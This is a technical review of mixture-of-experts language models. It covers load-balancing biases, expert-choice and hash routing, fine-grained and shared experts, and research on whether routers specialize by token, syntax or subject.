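Wang and colleagues trained models with 64 routed experts per layer, six of them active. Using biases instead of a load-balancing loss lowered perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 7.97 to 7.92 in one with 3 billion. Balance improved far more. In the smaller model, the busiest expert's load, averaged over layers, fell from 72% above an even share to 4% above it. These models computed each expert's score separately with a sigmoid function. With softmax scores, balance improved just as clearly, but perplexity barely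 changed, from 9.604 to 9.599.

The comparison also changed the scope of balancing. Wang and colleagues define the baseline's loss over a single sequence, whereas the biases respond to the load over a whole batch. The small improvement in perplexity could therefore have come from the wider scope instead of from removing the loss's gradient.

### DeepSeek-V3's use of biases

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, used loss-free balancing at a much larger scale. Its engineers updated the biases with a step size of 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion training tokens and froze them for the last 500 billion. They also kept a load-balancing loss, computed over each sequence, to prevent extreme imbalance within it, so the training was not strictly loss-free. The coefficient of this loss was 0.0001, a hundredth of the one Fedus and Zoph chose. Because of hardware constraints,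 each token could use experts on at most four of the eight machines that held a layer's experts.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares router biases with a pure load-balancing loss in two smaller models. In the larger one, with 229 billion parameters, using biases instead of the loss raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7% to 74.5%, and on the coding test HumanEval from 40.2% to 46.3%. It lowered the score on MMLU from 68.3% to 67.2%.

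A second experiment separates method from scope by adding a load-balancing loss computed over the whole batch.

| Model size | Loss over each sequence | Loss over each batch | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.258 | 2.253 | 2.253 |
| 3 billion | 2.085 | 2.080 | 2.080 |

The figures are prediction losses on held-out text. A difference of 0.005 corresponds to about 0.5% in perplexity, close to the 0.6% improvement Wang and colleagues found. Widening the scope of the ordinary balancing loss eliminated this difference, so at these sizes the balancing gradient did no measurable harm once the scope was the same.

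Qiu and colleagues independently reached a result similar to that of Falke and colleagues, who found only small differences between methods on the Amazon testbed when loads were counted over a wide scope. With loads counted over 512 sequences, Qiu and colleagues' 3.4-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 8.038 with the load-balancing loss and 8.080 with biases. Over four sequences, biases did clearly worse, at 8.521 against 8.167. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the models with biases used sigmoid scores and the others used softmax.

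DeepSeek's engineers also plotted expert load by domain for two 16-billion-parameter models, one trained with the load-balancing loss and the other with biases. They used three domains from the test set of the Pile, a public text collection, and divided each expert's load by its load under perfect balance, so a value of 2 would mean that an expert received twice its even share of a domain's tokens. Loads varied more between experts and domains in the model with biases, and the report describes this tendency in all layers.

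This is evidence of routing preference, which the report attributes to the wider scope of bias-based balancing. The plot has no third model trained with a batch-wise loss, so it can't show whether biases add anything beyond that scope. The engineers also didn't disable the heavily loaded experts to see what the model would lose.

Stronger routing preferences can overload some experts after training. If users suddenly send mostly code, the experts that specialize in code become overloaded. DeepSeek handles this by running extra copies of busy experts.

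Leading open models use different balancing methods. *DeepSeek-V4*, from 2026, keeps the biases and a small sequence-wise loss but drops the limit on how many machines a token can reach. Qwen3, from 2025, uses a global-batch loss. Li notes that it has no shared experts, so commonly needed abilities have to form among the routed ones.

### Expert-choice routing

In expert-choice routing, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens, up to a fixed quota. For T tokens and N experts, a quota of c = kT/N matches the total computation of top-k routing (*Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). Every expert then processes exactly c tokens, so the method needs no load-balancing loss.

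With the six tokens above and a quota of two, expert 1 picks A and B, expert 2 picks E and F, and expert 3 picks D and B. Token B passes through two experts and token C through none, even though C's score for expert 1 is 0.70. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) describes such uneven treatment as common. It can be an advantage, because some tokens may need more processing than others. According to *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), expert choice was meant to solve two problems, uneven loads and a fixed number of experts per token.

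The quota restricts specialization more rigidly than a penalty does. An expert that scores chemistry highly must fill its quota even from a batch with no chemistry, and can't exceed it when a batch has a lot. If the experts choose from a single sequence, each must process an equal share of it, whatever the subject.

Expert choice has a more serious problem in ordinary language models, which predict each token from earlier ones only. If A to F are consecutive tokens, expert 3 does not select C partly because D, which comes later, has a higher score. How the layer processes C therefore depends on D, the token the model must predict at that point. The model can exploit this leak during training, but when it generates text, the later tokens do not exist yet.

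Wang and colleagues calculated how much information could leak. If k of N experts are active per token on average, and R = k/N, the capacity is more than k · log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token in each layer. For 16 experts with two active, this is 2 × log₂ 7 = 5.6 bits, or about 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter model with expert choice to check whether it would use this capacity. When the experts chose from groups of 512 tokens instead of 8,192, the training loss fell abnormally, by about 10%. Shuffling the tokens before grouping them removed the drop, which is strong evidence that the model had been using information about the next token leaked through its routing.

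This is a reason to avoid expert choice in models that generate text from left to right. It matters much less in diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text together. The 2026 study applies expert choice to diffusion models.

### Balanced assignment

*BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) treats balancing as an assignment problem. During training, an algorithm assigns the same number of tokens to every expert in the way that maximizes the sum of the tokens' scores for their assigned experts. In the six-token example, the biases give the same assignment. Every balanced assignment includes each expert's bias twice, so the biases add the same amount to every balanced total. Since each token goes to the expert with its highest biased score, no other balanced assignment can have a higher total of original scores. BASE computes a new balanced assignment for each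 set of tokens, whereas biases approach balance over many batches.

BASE therefore gives every expert the same number of tokens, moving tokens with weak preferences to other experts where necessary. An expert can still favour a domain. Lewis and colleagues noticed that the tokens on one device usually come from the same domain, which could make it hard for experts to specialize, so they sent tokens to random devices first and balanced the resulting mixtures. This addressed the problem of balancing over too narrow a set of tokens four years before the Qwen experiments on the load-balancing loss.

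The assignment depends on later tokens, so it can leak information, as expert choice can. At inference, each token goes to its highest-scoring expert, and loads are no longer exactly equal. In training runs of about two and a half days on 128 processors, a BASE model with 44 billion parameters performed about as well as a standard model with two active experts, and better than a Switch model with one. Li explains that neither BASE nor expert choice replaced top-k routing, because allocating a whole batch of tokens jointly does not suit models that generate one token at a time.

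### Hash layers as a test of learned routing

In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) replaced the learned router with a table, built before training, that assigned each token in the vocabulary to one expert. To even out the loads, they went through the tokens from most to least frequent and gave each to the expert with the lightest load so far. A token such as "bank" therefore always goes to the same expert, though that expert can treat it differently in different sentences because it processes the token's hidden state.

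An expert in a hash layer handles an arbitrary collection of words. If the advantage of mixture-of-experts models came from learning to divide words by meaning, hash layers should do much worse than learned routing. The table lists perplexities for a dense model, a Switch model with a learned router, and a hash model. The dense model uses roughly the same computation as the other two but has fewer parameters.

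| Text | Sparse layers × experts | Dense | Switch | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit discussions | 1 × 64 | 24.90 | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| Reddit discussions | 1 × 128 | 24.90 | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Reddit discussions | 5 × 16 | 24.90 | 23.00 | 23.21 |
| Web and book text | 1 × 64 | 28.85 | 27.41 | 26.99 |
| Wikipedia, vocabulary of 8,000 | 1 × 16 | 12.58 | 11.67 | 11.58 |
| Wikipedia, vocabulary of 268,000 | 1 × 16 | 33.09 | 31.76 | 32.32 |

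Hashing performed better than learned routing in four of the six settings. Learned routing did better with five sparse layers of 16 experts, and with the very large vocabulary. Roller and colleagues suggest that learning to route matters more when there are few experts. They also compared hashing with BASE in models of 4.5 billion parameters, the largest they trained. The hash model performed better throughout training and completed about 11% more updates per second.

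Roller and colleagues tested other ways of building the table, using one layer of 64 experts on the Reddit text. A random table gave a perplexity of 23.22, almost as good as the balanced one. Grouping similar tokens in the same expert gave 23.90, while spreading them over different experts gave 23.17. Assigning experts by position in the text gave 25.07, slightly worse than the dense model. Extra parameters were useful only if each expert received a consistent set of tokens, though the set did not have to make sense to a human reader. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens are the hardest for a model to tell apart, so putting them in different experts gives it more capacity for fine distinctions.

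Stability may also explain part of the result. A learned router keeps changing which tokens an expert receives while the expert is still learning to process them, whereas a hash table's assignments stay fixed. Balance itself also matters, since without a load-balancing loss, the Switch model with 64 experts had a perplexity of 24.80, barely better than the dense model.

The hash results are good evidence that a mixture-of-experts model can beat a dense one without dividing text by subject. Lower perplexity is therefore weak evidence that experts have specialized by subject. A hash layer would spread a chemistry passage over many experts according to its individual words, and deleting one expert would affect an arbitrary set of words in every subject.

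These experiments are weaker evidence about learned routing today. They date from June 2021, before global-batch balancing, and used one active expert per token and at most five sparse layers. Widening the balancing scope has since brought gains with the same number of experts and the same computation per token, which suggests that the freedom to route by content helps.

Some developers and researchers still use hashing for limited purposes. DeepSeek-V4 uses hash routing in its first layers, where DeepSeek-V3 had dense feed-forward networks. In the 2021 results, by contrast, a single hash layer worked better late in the network than early. *BRANCH-MoE* (2026), a study of large embedding models, uses a hash router as one baseline to isolate what learned routing adds. That router hashes each example's whole feature vector, so similar examples can go to unrelated experts, whereas a token-based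 table sends every occurrence of a token to the same expert.

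## Smaller experts and always-on experts

Besides the balancing rules that control how many tokens each expert processes, developers choose the number and size of experts and whether some run on every token. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that these choices determine how far experts can specialize. They proposed splitting experts into smaller ones and running a few on every token. Many later models use one or both ideas.

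### Two problems with a few large experts

Dai and colleagues started from layers with 8 or 16 experts, one or two of them active per token. They expected such layers to have two problems, which they called knowledge hybridity and knowledge redundancy. Hybridity occurs because, with so few experts, each one receives tokens about many different subjects and has to store unrelated knowledge in the same weights. Redundancy occurs because tokens sent to different experts may need the same common knowledge, so several experts learn it separately.

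Balanced loads make some of this copying unavoidable. Suppose a layer sends each token to 2 of 16 experts, so each expert processes an eighth of the tokens. If every token needs the same knowledge from this layer, at least eight experts must hold it, because seven could serve at most seven eighths of the tokens.

### Splitting experts at constant computation

In a conventional feed-forward network, the first matrix expands a hidden state of d numbers to 4d, and the second reduces it back to d. Together they hold 8d² weights. Dividing the 4d intermediate values into four groups gives four fine-grained experts with 2d² weights each. If the layer activates four times as many experts, its size and computation per token stay the same, apart from a slightly larger router.

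| | Whole experts | Quarter-size experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the layer | 16 | 64 |
| Active per token | 2 | 8 |
| Expert weights stored | 16 × 8d² = 128d² | 64 × 2d² = 128d² |
| Expert weights used per token | 2 × 8d² = 16d² | 8 × 2d² = 16d² |
| Possible sets of active experts | 120 | 4,426,165,368 |
| Tokens per expert under even loads | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The outputs of an expert's four quarters add up to the output of the original expert, so a router that always selected those quarters together could reproduce any of the original 120 sets. The other sets are new, and they let the router combine knowledge more precisely. For a sentence about reaction rates, it could select one small expert useful for chemical names and another useful for equations, without activating everything else that two large experts had learned.

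The larger number of sets makes this possible, but the training objective doesn't require it. The router has 64 rows of weights, and the 64 scores they produce determine the set, so it doesn't learn a separate rule for each one. In a training run of 100 billion tokens, each set would occur only about 23 times on average in a given layer. A router could use billions of sets without dividing text in any meaningful way, for example by hashing each token to eight arbitrary experts.

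The last row of the table is another reason for caution. Each small expert still has to process an eighth of all tokens, so a small subject is no closer to filling an expert than it was before the split. Lowering that share would require more experts with the same number active, but splitting at constant computation increases both numbers.

### Shared experts

Splitting does not remove the need for copies either. By the same counting argument, at least eight of the 64 small experts must hold any knowledge that every token needs from the layer. A shared expert can replace those copies with one, because it processes every token and the balancing rule does not apply to it. The layer's output becomes

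y = Σⱼ Sⱼ(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where the first sum runs over the shared experts Sⱼ and the second over the selected routed experts. To keep computation constant, each shared expert takes the place of one active routed expert. With one shared expert and seven active out of 63 routed ones, the router has 553,270,671 possible sets, an eighth of the previous number. Dai and colleagues hoped that routed experts would then use their weights for more distinctive knowledge.

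Shared experts also have a practical advantage. Li notes that DeepSeek-V2 runs its shared experts while tokens are in transit between devices, which hides some of the communication time. Developers may therefore have reason to keep shared experts even if they do not improve the model's predictions.

### DeepSeekMoE's tests

Dai and colleagues trained several small models on 100 billion tokens each. Their main baseline was GShard, a 2020 design from Google that sends each token to two experts. All the sparse models in the table store about 2 billion parameters, except the enlarged GShard, whose experts are 1.5 times as large. The losses are on the Pile, and the last column is the percentage of TriviaQA trivia questions answered correctly.

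| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Loss | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | – | 2.060 | 4.9 |
| Hash layer | 16 | 1 | 1.932 | 6.5 |
| Switch | 16 | 1 | 1.881 | 8.9 |
| GShard | 16 | 2 | 1.867 | 10.2 |
| GShard, enlarged | 16 | 2 | 1.808 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1 shared, 63 routed | 1 shared, 7 routed | 1.808 | 16.6 |

DeepSeekMoE matched the loss of the enlarged GShard with two thirds of the expert weights. Learned routing also beat hashing in these experiments, unlike in most of Roller and colleagues' comparisons. In separate tests, turning one of GShard's experts into a shared expert improved most benchmark scores, and splitting the experts in two and then in four improved overall performance further. The number of shared experts hardly affected the loss, which was 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811 with one, two and four of the 64 experts shared.

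To test for redundancy, Dai and colleagues masked routed experts in the trained models. For each token, they blocked a fraction of the experts with the highest router probabilities, then let the router select the usual number from the rest. They compared DeepSeekMoE with the enlarged GShard because both had a loss of 1.808 before masking. Masking raised DeepSeekMoE's loss more, so they concluded that its routed experts were less redundant, since the remaining experts were poorer substitutes for the masked ones.

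That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison can't show which design change was responsible, because DeepSeekMoE has both smaller experts and a shared one. Each expert in the enlarged GShard is six times as large as one of DeepSeekMoE's, which leaves more room for overlapping knowledge. The router's probabilities may matter too. In both designs, an expert's weight is its probability among all the experts, so a substitute with a low probability may contribute little even if it has learned something useful.

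Greater damage from masking is not evidence that the experts hold knowledge of particular domains, because the test blocks different experts for different tokens and averages the loss over every kind of text. Experts that specialized in prepositions or word endings could be as hard to replace as experts in chemistry, and so could the experts in a hash layer, even though their vocabularies are arbitrary. To find domain knowledge, researchers would have to disable the same experts for every token and compare the damage across subjects.

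In another test, Dai and colleagues disabled the shared expert and activated one more routed expert to keep the computation constant. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414 (perplexity from 6.1 to 11.2), which was worse than that of the dense model with a tenth of the parameters. They inferred that the shared expert held essential knowledge that the routed experts lacked.

The test is strong evidence that this trained model depended on its shared expert, but weaker evidence that models need one, because the routed experts had always trained alongside it and did not have to learn what it already supplied. The dependence also matters for removing knowledge of a subject, since deleting routed experts would leave in place any information about it stored in the shared expert.

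Dai and colleagues also varied how many routed experts were active. With four active instead of seven, the trained model had about the same loss as GShard. A new model trained from the start with only three active routed experts still outperformed GShard, despite having half as many active expert weights. They took this as evidence that DeepSeekMoE acquires the knowledge it needs more accurately. The results are good evidence that the model uses its weights efficiently, but they don't show how the experts have divided the text.

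### Later evidence on expert size

In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) tested both of DeepSeekMoE's ideas while designing an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active. They compared layers with 1 of 8, 4 of 32 and 8 of 64 experts active, shrinking the experts to keep size and computation constant. After about 130 billion training tokens, going from 8 to 32 experts improved scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, by around 10%. Going to 64 added only 1–2%. The first step multiplied the number of possible sets of active experts by about 4,500 and the second by about 123,000, so the number of sets is a poor guide to how much splitting will help.

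Muennighoff and colleagues also tried starting with identical experts. This method, called sparse upcycling, copies the feed-forward networks of a trained dense model into every expert and continues training so that the copies can diverge. A model trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one after about 500 billion tokens and had overtaken it by about 600 billion tokens. They suggest this may be because the copied weights were already so well suited to a dense model that they had little room to change.

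Experts can be too small. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. Holding model size and computation constant, they raised the number of experts from 64 to 512, making each expert smaller. The loss fell and then rose, and was lowest when an expert's intermediate layer was about a sixth as wide as the hidden state, or 1/24 of the conventional width. When routing was poorly balanced, the best expert size was larger.

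Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, varied expert size and expert number separately in more than 2,000 training runs. Adding more experts of the same size consistently lowered the loss, even when the layer stored 128 times as many expert weights as each token used. When the stored and active weights were both fixed, the best expert width was a quarter to a half of the conventional width in models with 50 million active parameters, and an eighth or less in models with 300 million.

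These experts are still much larger than the ones Tian and colleagues recommend. Li, Rothermel and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's design, which tied expert size to the number of experts. Model size may also explain some of the difference, since the best expert size in their experiments shrank as models grew, and the earlier study included larger models.

They also tested whether splitting helps by itself by cutting the feed-forward network of a dense model into as many as eight pieces and keeping all of them active for every token. Performance got worse, whether the pieces were weighted equally or by a learned router. The advantage of small experts therefore seems to depend on storing more of them than each token uses.

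### Later evidence on shared experts

Muennighoff and colleagues found no benefit from a shared expert. They compared a model that activates 4 of 32 routed experts with one that activates a shared expert and 3 of 31 routed experts, and the model with the shared expert performed slightly worse. They suggest that the loss of flexibility, with the number of possible sets of active experts falling from 35,960 to 4,495, offset the benefit of isolating common knowledge. Their results on expert size make this explanation uncertain, since a far larger change in the number of sets had only a small effect.

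They still thought it was useful for some experts to run more often than others, but preferred to let the router learn which ones. The load-balancing loss penalizes this uneven use. When they removed the loss, the first layer initially sent every token to one expert. It later made some use of a second, but the rest stayed almost unused. With a shared expert, developers can have one heavily used expert without risking this collapse.

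Later models differ in whether they use shared experts. Qwen3 has none, while Wang, Bhagia and Min list a shared expert among *EMO*'s improvements over OLMoE. Their standard model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, outscored OLMoE, trained on 5 trillion, on four of five sets of benchmarks. But it also had twice as many experts, different normalization and a wider balancing scope, so this comparison can't show how much the shared expert contributed.

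More controlled comparisons also give conflicting results. Tian and colleagues replaced routed experts with shared ones while keeping the number of active experts constant. Loss was usually lowest when a small, nonzero fraction of the active experts was shared, and they recommend a single shared expert for large training runs. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, found that models with shared experts did significantly better than those without, though the exact fraction mattered little near the optimum. *Chain-of-Experts* (2025) describes a small test on mathematical training data in which a shared expert raised scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but made little difference on two other benchmarks and sometimes lowered the score slightly.

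Li, Rothermel and colleagues found that adding a shared expert left performance about the same or made it slightly worse in every configuration with equal-sized routed experts. The size of the shared expert does not obviously explain why other results differ. Their smallest shared expert took up an eighth of the active expert weights, close to the one-sixth share that worked best in Tian and colleagues' smaller training runs. Li, Rothermel and colleagues suspect that some of the opposing results come from fitting a formula with many free parameters to a narrow range of models.

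Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, found that whether shared experts help can depend on how many experts are active. They trained matched models with and without two shared experts at four sizes, from 100 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Shared experts helped when six experts were active in total, but the benefit shrank or disappeared with ten. Without shared experts, going from six to ten active experts lowered perplexity by 0.87 to 2.23, depending on model size. With them, the largest drop was 0.58, and perplexity rose slightly at two of the four sizes.

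This pattern does not explain every disagreement between the studies. OLMoE's shared expert gave no benefit with only four experts active, but Tian and colleagues' sharing ratios imply that theirs helped with about twelve active. The effect is probably small and sensitive to other training choices, which fits Tian and colleagues' description of shared experts as a secondary influence on efficiency.

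### Comparisons that measured specialization

Few of the controlled studies measured specialization directly. Falke and colleagues found that their results on balancing scope still held when they changed expert size in their language testbed. But those results concern routing preference, so they don't show whether smaller experts do more distinctive work.

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, came closer to measuring functional specialization by disabling one expert at a time in trained models and recording how much the prediction loss rose. The median rise, which they call the knockout cost, was higher in layers with fewer experts, and expert size did not affect it. This seems to count against the idea that smaller experts specialize more.

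However, the effect of knocking out an expert also depends on how much of the layer's work that expert does. Jha and colleagues kept the number of active weights constant, so when they halved the size of the experts, they doubled the number active. With 64 quarter-size experts and four active, each expert processes 1/16 of the tokens and supplies 1/4 of the active expert weights for each of those tokens. With 64 eighth-size experts and eight active, each processes 1/8 of the tokens and supplies 1/8 of the weights. In both cases an expert does 1/64 of the layer's work, compared with 1/16 in a layer of 16 experts, and that difference alone could produce the pattern they found.

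Comparing models with the same architecture avoids this problem. Jha and colleagues kept the total number of training tokens constant but trained some models on repeated passes over a smaller set of text. In models with 80 million active parameters and 16 experts, the knockout cost after 32 passes was 1.1 times that after a single pass. With 128 experts, it was 2.3 times. The experts had become harder to replace, but at 32 passes the sparse models predicted new text worse than dense ones. Dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, reduced both the knockout cost and the overfitting. An expert can therefore be hard to replace partly because it has memorized its share of the training text.

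Li, Ma and colleagues studied shared experts by comparing two matched models with about 500 million parameters and 66 experts per layer, eight of them active. In one model, two of the experts were shared. Disabling a shared expert raised perplexity far more than disabling a routed one, consistent with Dai and colleagues' result. Li, Ma and colleagues then replaced the learned router with random selection, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this harmed the model with shared experts much less than the model without them.

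Li, Ma and colleagues repeated the random-routing test at different points in training. Without shared experts, the damage from random routing grew steadily, which suggests that the choice of expert was becoming more important. With shared experts, the damage hardly grew between 20% and 50% of the way through training. They interpret this as a sign that shared experts slow specialization, the opposite of what Dai and colleagues hoped shared experts would achieve.

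They also found that selecting different routed experts changed a layer's output proportionally less when shared experts were present. This evidence is weaker because they divided the change by the size of the whole output, which includes the shared experts' contribution. A large shared contribution would lower the ratio even if the routed experts differed from one another as much as before. The random-routing test avoids this problem because it measures the effect on the model's predictions.

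Whether shared experts help can depend on the training method. Early in training, Li, Ma and colleagues' MirrorMoE fills some of a token's active expert slots with experts that the router scores very low, and gives their outputs almost no weight, so fewer experts contribute. It gradually returns to ordinary routing. In the 2.4-billion-parameter model with shared experts, it lowered perplexity from 21.17 to 20.50. With MirrorMoE, models with shared experts outperformed those without them at every size and number of active experts tested. The method made little difference to models without shared experts, which supports the view that shared experts had been making it harder for the router to learn.

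Shared experts also do not handle all of the processing that is common across subjects. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the router favored the same core of routed experts across subjects, even in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has two shared experts in each mixture-of-experts layer.

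## Whether routing follows the token, its syntax or its subject

Researchers who record which experts a router selects have reached very different conclusions. Some describe experts for punctuation or verbs, some describe experts for scientific papers, and others find almost no pattern. Part of this disagreement is real, but much of it arises because they examine different layers and token positions and compare their counts with different baselines. All of the evidence concerns routing preference.

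The token "cell" can appear in an article about enzymes or one about prisons. If routing follows token identity, "cell" goes to the same experts in both articles. If routing follows syntax, it goes to the same experts as other nouns. If routing follows the subject, it goes to the same experts as the rest of the article, including "the" and "of". These possibilities are hard to tell apart because an article's subject determines many of its words.

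### Early counts

Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, ran a batch of text through a model and inspected the experts by hand. The model's encoder read text in which numbered placeholder tokens marked gaps, and its decoder filled the gaps. Both had six mixture-of-experts layers of 32 experts. Every encoder layer had at least one expert that specialized in placeholders, and some other encoder experts mostly received punctuation, articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names or numbers. Many experts showed no clear pattern, and Zoph and colleagues picked out ones that did, so the examples show only that such experts exist.

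Zoph and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely the router spread the placeholders. With 32 experts, entropy is 0 if one expert receives every placeholder and about 3.5 if all experts receive equal shares. It was between 1.2 and 2.2 in the encoder's layers, equivalent to an even spread over three to nine experts. In every decoder layer it was 3.4, equivalent to about 30 experts. They suspected that balancing contributed to the difference. The training code balanced loads within groups of 2,048 tokens in the encoder but only 456 in the decoder, where placeholders also made up a larger share of the tokens. When one kind of token fills more of a group, the router has to spread it over more experts to keep the loads balanced.

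They gave a similar explanation for why no expert specialized in a language in a multilingual version of the model. A balancing group usually held two to four sequences, and therefore only a few languages, so balancing pushed every expert to process all of those languages. The experts did group similar words across languages, such as English "for" and French "pour". In their experiments, a global balancing loss usually made both balance and performance worse, whereas the later Qwen and Amazon experiments succeeded with wide balancing scopes.

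In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sorted inputs in several ways and plotted the share of tokens that each of 32 experts received, by default in the third mixture-of-experts layer. Most experts received similar shares from every domain, though one received a slightly larger share of code and another of books. The shares were also similar across four programming languages. They differed more clearly across natural languages, and simplified and traditional Chinese tokens went disproportionately to the same two experts.

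Xue and colleagues found the sharpest pattern when they sorted by token. The tokens "ed" and "an" each went consistently to the same few experts, even though "ed" ends many different words and "an" can be a word or the start of "another". They called this context-independent specialization and concluded that the router follows token identity instead of meaning. Similar tokens also shared experts. The tokens routed most often to one expert included "can", "will" and "would", and those routed most often to another included "have", "has" and "had".

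Routing by token can look like routing by subject. The expert that was slightly more likely to receive code was also more likely to receive equals signs and line breaks, which are common in code and mathematics. Suppose equals signs make up 4% of code tokens and 0.2% of prose tokens, and one expert receives all of them and nothing else. That expert's share of code tokens would be 20 times its share of prose tokens, even though the router used no context.

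These preferences formed early. In OpenMoE they hardly changed between checkpoints, even after the developers cut the share of code in the training data from 52% to 20% and changed the training objective. Xue and colleagues reasoned that once an expert has learned to process a token, sending that token elsewhere raises the loss, which pushes the router back to its first choice. Muennighoff and colleagues later measured the same tendency in OLMoE. After 1% of training, up to about 60% of the router's selections in a layer matched those of the final model, compared with 12.5% by chance. After 40% of training, about 80% matched.

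Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for experts in subjects such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. Their model, Mixtral, has eight experts per layer and sends each token to two of them. They measured each expert's share of tokens from different subsets of the Pile in the first, sixteenth and last layers. In all three layers, the shares were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed, and only marginally. In samples of text, however, the indentation of code always went to the same experts, and words such as "self" in Python often did. They saw this as a sign that the router responds to syntax.

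They also counted how often two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert. With eight experts, this would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. The rate was about 14% in the first layer, 24–28% in the sixteenth and 20–26% in the last. Consecutive tokens usually differ, so a router that used only token identity would repeat its choice not much more often than chance, as in the first layer. The higher rate in the sixteenth suggests the router there also responds to something neighboring tokens share. But that layer used its experts in nearly the same proportions for biology and philosophy, so the shared feature was probably not the broad subject.

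Two other studies also found little division by subject. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, observed weak specialization by topic when a router chose experts for a whole sequence, and none when it chose for each token. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated the Mixtral count on a newer model, using about 10 million tokens from 16 Pile subsets, and again concluded that the experts' domains do not align with the subsets. The paper acknowledged that experts could follow syntax or finer subjects that cut across the subsets, but argued that many plausible divisions by subject would still make some subsets stand out.

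### Words that come with subjects

OLMoE gave a different picture. Muennighoff and colleagues defined one measure for domains and another for words:

Domain specialization = N(i, D) / N(D)

Vocabulary specialization = N(i, v) / N(v)

Here N(D) is the number of tokens from domain D, and N(i, D) is the number of those the router sends to expert i. N(v) and N(i, v) are the same counts for occurrences of one vocabulary item v. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so uniform routing gives each expert a domain specialization of 12.5%. Mixtral selects 2 of 8, so the corresponding figure is 25%.

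On arXiv papers and GitHub code, many OLMoE experts received far more or far less than their baseline share of 12.5% of tokens. One expert in the first layer received nearly all arXiv tokens. On C4, a broad sample of web text, the router used the experts much more evenly. Token identity alone is unlikely to explain both results, because scientific papers and web pages share most of their common words. Mixtral's experts stayed close to their 25% baseline in every domain and layer examined.

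Muennighoff and colleagues measured vocabulary specialization by counting only the expert with the highest router probability, which gives a chance level of 1.6%. The table gives examples from layer 7, with the percentage of each token's occurrences that went to the expert.

| Expert | Tokens it often receives | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Jesus (98%), pray (81%), Quran (80%) | Religion |
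| 43 | Armenian (100%), Iraq (95%), Singapore (88%) | Places and nationalities |
| 3 | brother (91%), daughter (78%), wife (70%) | Family |
| 4 | sq (89%), PCR (46%), median (41%) | Measurement and science |
| 23 | Therefore (55%), So (46%), But (38%) | Connecting words |
| 0 | pills (93%), login (82%), Essay (81%) | Perhaps commercial spam |

The first four experts in the table specialize in particular words, but these words are associated with subjects, which helps explain the domain results. Muennighoff and colleagues note that expert 4 is active on both arXiv papers and GitHub code, where measurements are common, and that expert 3 is one of the three most active experts in this layer on books, where family terms are common. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) uses automatic labeling on OLMoE and produces similar descriptions for some of the same experts, such as sporting and biographical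 terms for an expert that receives "Olympic" and "rugby".

Some of the percentages are less informative than they look. The sample included any token that appeared at least ten times, and ten occurrences can come from one or two web pages. A score of 100% could then be due to the page rather than the token. Expert 0 may be an example, because "pills", "login" and "Essay" have little in common except the kind of page they appear on.

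Muennighoff and colleagues also grouped tokens by the next token the model predicted. In later layers, routing depended more on this prediction than on the current token. In "the capital of France is", for example, a late layer may route "is" according to the predicted word "Paris". Because the prediction depends on the whole context, experts in a late layer can specialize strongly in certain vocabulary even when the layer routes the same input token differently in different sentences.

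The OLMoE paper takes its experts' domain preferences as a sign that their knowledge overlaps little. Routing counts don't establish that, because two experts can receive tokens from different domains and still have learned many of the same facts.

### Training from scratch or from a dense model

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts are less specialized because its developers used sparse upcycling, copying the experts from a dense model, Mistral 7B. Xue and colleagues give the same explanation after finding strong preferences for particular tokens in OpenMoE and DeepSeekMoE but not in Mixtral. They add that a dense model has already learned to represent meaning before its developers create the experts, so the router is less likely to rely on token identity.

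The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Both teams relied on the same outside source for Mixtral's origin, a 2023 post by Tianle Cai. Mixtral also differs from OLMoE in the number and size of its experts. With even loads, each Mixtral expert processes a quarter of all tokens, so its share of any domain's tokens can be at most four times its average share. An OLMoE expert processes an eighth of all tokens, so its share can reach eight times its average.

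Training a model from scratch does not by itself produce domain preferences. OpenMoE was trained from scratch, yet its experts all received almost the same mixture of domains. A better test would be to train two models with the same data, load balancing and expert configuration, one from scratch and one initialized from a dense model, and compare their routing by domain.

### Similar hidden states, similar experts

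Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) approach the question mathematically in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. The router is a matrix P, so the scores of two hidden states h and h′ differ by P(h − h′). If the hidden states are close together, their scores must be close too.

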